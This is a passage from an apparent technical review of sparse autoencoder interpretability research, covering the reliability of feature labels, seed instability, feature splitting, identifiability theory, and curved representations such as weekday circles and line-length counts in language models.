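In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. Another language model described a sample of latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated each latent. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. In the smallest, they worked less well for random networks, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that shuffling the weights of their one-layer model made its latents harder to interpret.

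A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, but it transforms the word "dog" consistently, so an SAE can find a direction for the word. "The word 'dog'" is an accurate label for that direction. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the labels' scores fell to near chance.

They then measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but not of random ones, where latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. This clear difference had not shown up in the label scores. But a wide spread is not enough to show that a latent represents something abstract, because the latents in the noise control also had a wide spread and made no sense. The latent also needs a good label score.

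The result from Heap and colleagues means that a label such as "the word 'dog'" can pass the tests for information and selectivity even in a network that has learned nothing. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. But a good label score cannot replace ablation, because only the test for use can show that the latent matters.

### When a simple probe does better

If latents correspond to concepts, they should make it easier to build a classifier, especially when labelled examples are scarce, because a researcher could pick a few relevant latents instead of working out a direction from the examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between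 the two classes. The baselines, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, worked directly on the activations.

To measure what a researcher would gain from having an SAE, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was the best choice in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes brought no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes, and they didn't beat logistic regression on average when the labels contained random errors. The experiments used the layer on which the baselines did best, which may have put the SAE probes at a small disadvantage, but this probably doesn't explain such a consistent result.

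In a further experiment, an SAE probe with eight latents learned to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was tested on sentences in another language. One latent was labelled "mentions of living rooms", and another was labelled as being about objects and materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent whose label a language model ranked as most relevant raised the area under the curve (the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) by 0.024. The labels in this task were therefore accurate enough to show which latent to keep. But in another task, recognising politicians, the probe seemed to need all eight latents. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

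Korznikov and colleagues cite two more comparisons that went against SAEs. Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs on AxBench, their benchmark for steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results in March 2025 from tests that included detecting harmful intent, and it made SAE research a lower priority.

These comparisons are evidence against using a single latent as a detector because of its label, but they don't directly show that the label is wrong. A latent labeled "living rooms" that is active on 60% of the sentences about living rooms and on no others is labeled correctly, but a probe that finds 95% of those sentences will outperform it. A single latent may also do worse because the SAE leaves out part of each activation, which may contain the concept, or because the concept forms a curve instead of a single direction and is spread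 over several latents.

### Birds with striped bellies

A more direct test compares latents with concepts that people have marked in the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers first matched latents to annotated attributes of images. But a match can be misleading, because a latent for "striped belly" might respond to a background that often appears with striped birds. They therefore made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with stripes. A latent for stripes should be active only for the image with stripes.

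These two measures were the only ones in their evaluation that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, so the trained SAEs' scores must reflect something they learned. But the untrained SAEs had random weights, which made them a weaker baseline than the partly trained ones of Korznikov and colleagues. The paired images also show only what a latent responds to, not whether the vision model uses it.

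Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did. Klotz and colleagues counted a concept as present if any latent in its group was active, which raises recall and can fill gaps such as the one at "short". Zhang and colleagues instead required every latent in a group to be active, which removes false alarms. In one of their image SAEs, F1 for the tench, a freshwater fish, rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five. Both results suggest that a dictionary can represent a concept even when no single latent matches it well.

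Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. With more latents to choose from, the best one will match better even if it has nothing to do with the concept. Klotz and colleagues saw the same inflation in untrained SAEs and subtracted it from their scores. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

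Defenders of SAEs reply that comparisons with probes don't test the main use of an SAE, which is to find concepts that nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such uses.

Kantamneni and colleagues mention two earlier studies that support the reply. In one, researchers used SAE latents to identify and remove bias in a classifier. In the other, SAEs revealed undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. But each study examined only one example in detail, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that such studies varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with other methods.

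Zhang and colleagues provide broader evidence by looking, without any human labels, for pairs of latents where one was active on most of the other's tokens. Latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, came under one for news media. In most pairs the broader latent was too general to be informative, but when it was reasonably specific, 70% of the pairs were a category and a member of it. They also examined the tokens that two latents had in common. A latent for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs overlapped on words for adding, inserting and deleting, a concept that is in neither latent's label. A simple rule fitted 31% of such overlaps well, but some of the others had no apparent meaning.

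Kantamneni and colleagues tested the reply more directly by using latents to look for misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets. The latents pointed to such problems, but the researchers later got similar results with simple baselines, so at least in these cases an SAE was not necessary.

The reply also makes it harder to check labels. Someone who uses a latent to detect mentions of living rooms can count its mistakes on labelled examples, but someone who has just discovered a concept has only a description and the latent's strongest activations. That kind of evidence looked good for random networks and did not reveal the gap at "short". A discovered label therefore still needs testing on new examples, including near misses such as "getBean" for the "b" latent.

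## Would a second extraction find the same features?

A researcher who trains an SAE chooses the size of the dictionary, a limit on how many latents can be active, and a random starting point. None of these choices changes the network. If a latent disappears when one of them changes, its label may describe one way of dividing up the activations rather than a unit of the network.

Suppose a network represents thunder along (1, 0) and lightning along (0, 1), and every text that mentions one also mentions the other, each with a strength between 1 and 2. A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs every activation exactly, but so does a dictionary with the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). For example, the activation (1, 1) is one third of (2, 1) plus one third of (1, 2). The training objective of an SAE with a limit of two active latents does not favor the first dictionary, although only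 the first has a latent for thunder. If some texts mentioned thunder alone, the second dictionary could not reconstruct their activations, because (1, 0) would require a negative latent value, which ordinary SAEs do not allow.

### The same data from different starting points

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. They were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

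The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, 30% did.

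The threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length. The similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, so most latents below the threshold were well below it. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had labels that scored well. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words.

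The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty had found over 90% overlap in GPT-2. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to measure consistency routinely, reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. That score is an average correlation between paired latents, while the 42% is a share above a threshold, so the two are not directly comparable.

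Agreement between SAEs can also be an artefact of how they were initialised. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed, so matches between those SAEs may be partly due to the shared seed.

The latents that disappear differ systematically from those that reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and responded more to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions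 than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarer activity.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions collectively covered much the same part of activation space in every run. The dictionaries for thunder and lightning are a simple example, since (2, 1) and (1, 2) are different directions from (1, 0) and (0, 1) but span the same plane. This suggests that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up real structure rather than noise. But the shared region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole layer's, so it only slightly narrows down where a concept is.

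A latent that reappears in every run can still misrepresent the network. The loss favours a latent that combines "short" with its first letter, whatever the starting point, so the same error may appear in many SAEs.

### Larger dictionaries and narrower latents

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. This replacement of one latent with several narrower ones is called feature splitting. It would be harmless if it only made the distinctions finer, since "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be correct labels.

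In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and "stitched" latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

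Adding a new latent to the smaller SAE reduces the reconstruction error if the latent carries information that the SAE lacks. If the SAE already has that information, the error rises because the reconstruction includes it twice. For example, if a cat's activation is (1, 0), two cat latents with a value of 1 would reconstruct it as (2, 0). In that case, the researchers can replace the old latent with the new one.

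The SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the SAE with 768 latents had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE made larger errors on text where the "make sure" latent was active. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. So the larger SAE captured information that the smaller one missed, rather than just splitting the same latents more finely.

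Some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the training pressure to activate few latents, which also favours a combined latent for a cat and a car. Suppose pictures show a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape needs six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with a latent for each combination needs nine, but a blue square activates only one.

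Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE, as if those directions were activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The four wrong answers were random, which made the task easier, but the meta-SAE's latents also closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

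But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A latent for another famous German physicist would share most of its parts with the Einstein latent, and whatever distinguishes the two may be in the unexplained 45%. The experiment is good evidence that latents have parts in common, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of such parts. It also doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the parts or the whole. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist.

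### When only one dictionary fits

Under some conditions, sparse dictionary learning has a unique answer, apart from the order and sign of the directions. One condition is that few features are active at once, which *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls essential for recovering them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true directions minimise an SAE's loss in the extreme case where two features are almost never active at once. The proof assumes that the dictionary is large enough and that no two true directions point partly the same way.

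Real activations usually contain many features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give four conditions under which separate runs should then find nearly the same dictionary and latent values:

- The SAE reconstructs the activations accurately.
- The data contain enough examples to cover the range of activations.
- Concepts that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions.
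- Concepts occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

The third condition has an exact form. If *D* is the dictionary and *z* a list of latent values, the squared length of *Dz* must stay close to that of *z*:

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

Here δ is a small number that would be 0 if the directions were at right angles. The directions in an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be at right angles, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for latents that are active in the same activation or in either of two activations being compared. This condition prevents two different sparse codes from producing the same activation.

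The dictionary with latents for a cat, a car and their combination violates this condition, because it can represent a picture of both exactly with either the two separate latents or the combined one. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, SAEs can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents on the same input. So finding the same dictionary twice is not enough to make a label reliable, because the label also depends on when the latent is active.

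Real activations probably break all four conditions somewhere. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation unexplained. Some London boroughs were apparently too rare to get their own latents. Features for related places in San Francisco have similar directions, and the word "short" never occurs without the property "starts with s". Concepts that form a curve are also difficult because several sets of directions may cover them equally well.

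Some of the instability also comes from the SAE's design. The usual encoder may be too simple to find the best latent values, even with a known dictionary. Nelson and colleagues modified the design, partly by allowing negative latent values, and report better stability and lower reconstruction error than with a standard TopK SAE.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that there is a right answer. They suppose that a model's activation for any text *x* is an exact sum:

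*f*(*x*) = *z*₁(*x*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*x*)*a*₂ + … + *z*_M(*x*)*a*_M

Each *a* is a direction and each *z* is the strength of a feature, with at most K of the M features active at once. The directions must be distinct enough that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic because of a uniqueness theorem. If every combination of K features occurs, with enough variation in their strengths, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents, and a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K for some inputs. The "blue square" dictionary uses fewer active latents only because no shape has two colours, so many combinations never occur.

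The theorem does not show that atoms exist. To make the theory testable, Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE too small to represent every atom should still recover the most common ones, provided that the limit on active latents suits the data. Larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

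| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one | 73% and 69% of directions in the two SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at all five larger sizes |
| SAEs trained on different texts have latents in common | 26–59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions |
| Large SAEs recover both general concepts and special cases | For word beginnings, places and species, recovery was best at the two largest sizes |

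A general latent can disappear and then return as SAEs get larger. In a small SAE, one latent was active for nearly all the inputs that began with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best match was active for only 24% of the inputs beginning with "ab", because narrower latents were active instead. With 131,072 latents, a general latent was again active for 95% of those inputs. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. Feature splitting may therefore often come from too strict a limit on the number of active latents, rather than from the lack of a general feature in the model.

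These results count against the view that every change in dictionary size produces a new set of features. They are weaker evidence that the features are atoms. Frequent patterns in text might produce the same latents in many dictionaries even if the model does not use them as units, and none of the three predictions is about how the model uses a latent. Principal component analysis is also an easy baseline to beat, and the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used would be a harder one.

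The theory is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, because the number of shared latents can rise while their fraction of the dictionary falls. For instance, if the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. The theory less easily explains why overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose allowed more active latents, unless their original limit was already high enough.

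Even if atoms exist, the activations may not fully determine their directions. Suppose that every text about poodles is also about dogs, and that the network represents poodles with the direction *P* and dogs with the direction *D*. One SAE could represent a poodle text as *D* + *P*, and another could represent the same activation as 1.5*D* + (*P* − 0.5*D*). Their poodle latents would be active on exactly the same texts, so the label "poodle" would be equally accurate for both. But steering with *P* could have different effects from steering with *P* − 0.5*D*.

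### Stability by constraint

Another approach is to restrict the directions an SAE can learn. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. The full dataset was too large to use directly, so they grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and used each cluster's average instead. A relaxed version lets each direction differ slightly from the weighted average.

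On the vision model DINOv2, the stability score (the average similarity of paired directions) was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed version. Reconstruction was almost as good, with 89.3% of the variance explained instead of 89.5%. But the dictionary's coherence, which is high when the dictionary contains very similar directions, increased from 0.73 to 0.97. Very similar directions make it harder to determine which latent should be active.

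Some of the stability may also come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published pseudocode, it starts as a set of cluster averages, so runs that use the same clusters begin with the same directions. Better evidence comes from pictures that combined four known objects, such as gems. The relaxed SAE's latents indicated whether an object was present with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of possible objects.

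The constraint can also make a wrong answer stable. In the example of thunder and lightning, no average of real activations points along the thunder direction, (1, 0), because lightning is always present too. A strict archetypal SAE could therefore never find that direction, however often someone retrained it.

### No privileged features, or no method that finds them?

Unstable dictionaries alone do not show that a network has no privileged set of features, meaning one that is correct whatever the researcher's purpose. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations had a correct set of features, but most types of SAE failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their SAEs to a loss function with many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves.

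Williams and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that there is one right answer. They compare decomposing a network to describing an animal, which can be done by organ or by cell. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, and feature splitting need not be a fault. This is a good defence of using both "base64" and "digits in base64". It is less convincing when two SAEs with the same size and settings disagree, since they differ in random seed, not in level of description.

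The evidence against a privileged set of features would be stronger if two dictionaries were equally good at fitting the activations and at predicting the effects of interventions. The two dictionaries for thunder and lightning meet only the first condition. If a later layer responds to (1, 0) but not to (0, 1), the network uses thunder as a unit, even though the activations alone could not show this. Researchers would have to trace what the later layer responds to, although circuits may also have more than one adequate description.

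## What if a concept is a curve or a surface rather than a direction?

A text either mentions thunder or it doesn't, so one direction could be enough to represent thunder. But the days of the week form a cycle of seven values, and ages, temperatures and colours have many values, some closer together than others. If a network arranges such values along a curve or surface (a manifold), a dictionary of separate directions may describe the concept badly, even when every direction has a sensible label.

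### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for finding concepts in networks assume some version of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims:

- Every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line.
- An activation is the sum of a few such representations.

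The hypothesis predicts that a linear probe can read a concept from an activation, and that adding the concept's direction makes the model treat the concept as present. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the second prediction in symbols, following earlier work by Park and colleagues:

Pr(*m* = 1 | ℓ + α*d*) > Pr(*m* = 1 | ℓ)

Here ℓ is the model's representation of the text so far, *d* is the concept's direction, α is a positive number, and *m* is 1 if the concept is present.

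There is good evidence for many such directions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites linear representations of place, time and the truth of statements. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that such representations arise in a simple mathematical model of how language models learn. But Engels and colleagues point out that this model assumes binary concepts. The proof therefore gives much less reason to expect directions for the days of the week than for concepts that are either present or absent.

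*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis a family of hypotheses, and a circle satisfies some of them but not others. A circle lies in a flat plane, so a linear probe can read both of its coordinates, and a network can add it to other representations. Engels and colleagues accept that a circle is linear in this sense and reject only the claim that every representation is one-dimensional.

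### Four latents or seven?

Suppose a network represents the days as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. A seventh of a turn is about 51 degrees, so if Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Monday is 0.87 away from both Tuesday and Sunday, and 1.95 away from Thursday. If the days were instead in order along a straight line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends.

An SAE can reconstruct all seven points from four latents, one each for the positive and negative directions of the two axes. Each axis needs two latents because latent values can't be negative.

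| Day | Position | Latent (1, 0) | Latent (−1, 0) | Latent (0, 1) | Latent (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.97 |
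| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

None of these latents represents a single day, and only their four values together identify the day. The latent along (1, 0) is most active on Monday, so a researcher who looked only at its strongest activations would label it "Monday", but it is also active on Sunday and Tuesday. The latent along (−1, 0) is equally active on Thursday and Friday.

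A second SAE has seven latents, each pointing at one day, with a threshold of 0.7. Each latent is active only on its own day, because the neighbouring days reach just 0.62 along its direction, so all seven labels are accurate. The sparsity penalty is also lower, at λ per day compared with an average of 1.27λ for the four latents, so training will favour the seven latents if the dictionary has room for them.

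But the latent values no longer encode the order of the week. Monday is now (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so any two days differ by the same amount. The order is now encoded only in the latents' directions, where Monday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday and −0.90 with Thursday, so a researcher who read only the labels and values would report seven unrelated concepts.

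### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To exclude shapes made of simpler parts, they defined a representation as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, but the two coordinates of the weekday circle are not, because if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

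They then grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In both models, some groups produced circles with the days of the week or the months in order, and another group in GPT-2 produced a circle of the years of the twentieth century. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked the GPT-2 groups for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few other interpretable shapes, so it is unclear how common such representations are.

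To test whether models use these circles to calculate, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a well-formed circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

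In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a linear probe found the circle in the activation for the day or month in the question. In early layers, moving the point to another day's position and setting the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Since the rest of the activation no longer varied with the day, the plane of the circle must have carried nearly all the information about the day that the model needed. Tests of other points in the plane in Mistral 7B showed that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

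These interventions show that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it adds days by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead converts the question into ordinary addition. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February. Copying the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an addition prompt made the model give the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, though both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of months. One circle represents the month in the question and another, in later layers, represents the answer, but the arithmetic in between does not depend on either.

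### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle through the seven points for the days of the week also contains the points between them, which don't necessarily mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these in-between points do have meaning in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "Monday" was, and "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday.

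Steering can also test whether a concept is a curve. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle and far from every day. The midpoint of the arc between them is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the model's activations over questions with the same answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along each path.

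The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and on average over weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curve did 2.8 times better. Starting from the outputs instead, they then searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. For weekdays, the path they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42.

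Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are nevertheless seven separate states arranged in a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, where an activation is already close to a prediction of the next word, and predictions can shift smoothly from one day to the next. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Small changes to the activation had the least effect in seven regions, each centred on a day and extending inwards and outwards like a spoke.

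They also looked for inputs that would fall between two days:

- Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much.
- Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.
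- Prompts that were unsure between two days moved the activation towards the centre, not around the circle.

The result for the predicted hour directly undermines the idea that the circle represents continuous time. It suggests that the shift Engels and colleagues saw is real but does not affect the hour the model predicts. The sensitivity pattern is weaker evidence, because Gupta and colleagues found that it came partly from the output scores of the weekday names. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces, and note that weekdays are an easy case for their view because there are only seven. A model might treat the points between two colours differently.

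### Counting the characters in a line

The number of characters in a line can take far more values than the day of the week. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit, even though it receives tokens rather than letters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

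Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe on the residual stream still predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985. A linear probe can do well on such a curve if the values along some direction rise fairly steadily with the count, so its success doesn't show that the model represents line length as a single direction.

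They also found ten latents active on overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. Two were usually active at a time, and the ten together reconstructed the curve closely. "About 45 characters into the line" is a fair label for one of them, but the model's estimate depends on the relative activations of neighbouring latents.

There is strong evidence that the model uses this representation of the character count. Ablating the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt where the line had reached 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the count without any intervention on the activations, so the model makes the kind of natural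 mistake that the test for misrepresentation requires.

A curve has two advantages over a straight line here. First, it can keep 150 counts distinguishable, whereas on a straight line the network would have to make the largest activations very long or put neighbouring counts very close together. Second, it makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the line of text, which the model has to do to tell whether that line is nearly full. If the count and the width were both single numbers, multiplying them at a count of 45 would give 45 × 50 = 2,250 for a width of 50 and 45 × 80 = 3,600 for a width of 80, so the larger product would belong to the line with more room.

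Because the counts and widths lie on curves, the model can rotate one curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Certain attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, perform this rotation. Before it, the cosine similarity between count and width directions is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 for pairs where the line is almost full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they indicate how many characters remain. The shape is therefore part of the explanation, which it was not for addition with months.

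The exact shape is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's character counts and found an *R*² of only 0.18 over the range from 20 to 300 characters. A term like "helix" may therefore describe a curve over only part of its range.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) asked what SAEs do with such shapes. They first collected examples from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for about 900 colour codes formed a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Activations for days formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. When the researchers moved an activation step by step through the average positions for different temperatures, the model's probability of continuing with words such as "freezing", "chilly"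 or "hot" changed smoothly.

They classify the shapes for age and temperature as lines, so neither is a clear counterexample to the linear hypothesis. Age may still be curved elsewhere in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, at layer 28, distances along a fitted curve of ages correlated at 0.999 with differences in the model's output, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.36.

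Bhalla and colleagues then replace the sum of directions with a sum of points on shapes:

*x* = *f*₁(*m*₁) + *f*₂(*m*₂) + …

Each *m* is a point on one concept's manifold, each *f* places that manifold in activation space, and only a few concepts contribute to any activation. The activation for "a cold Tuesday" would be the sum of a point on the temperature line and a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues adopt the model to prove results about it, and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

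They describe three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the flat subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group reconstructs every point.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region and is silent elsewhere, like the seven latents for the days.
- **Dilution:** many latents cover overlapping regions, several of them redundantly, and no small group accounts for the whole.

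Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which each latent covers part of the manifold. The four latents along the axes come close to capture, though at most two are active for any given day.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition for capture. Let *k* be the number of dimensions of the flat subspace, which is 2 for a circle, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose that *k* of the latents exactly span the subspace, that the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, and that

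μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

If the dictionary contains the right group of latents and no two of its directions are too similar, an idealised decoder that searches the dictionary for the best latents will capture the manifold, with an error of the same order. The limit on similarity is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for the six-dimensional character count.

An ordinary SAE is unlikely to meet this condition for our weekday circle. The idealised decoder needs only two latents because it can use negative values. An SAE whose latents can't be negative needs at least three in the plane to reach every day, and among any three directions in a plane, two have a similarity of at least 0.5, ignoring sign. The theorem shows that capture is possible with a good dictionary, but not that a trained encoder will achieve it.

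### Testing with known shapes

To see what trained SAEs do, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds: six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these manifolds, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once, and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold.

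Capture was best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when more were active, the SAEs moved towards dilution. Even the best result can't have been complete capture, because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents can't cover ten dimensions at once.

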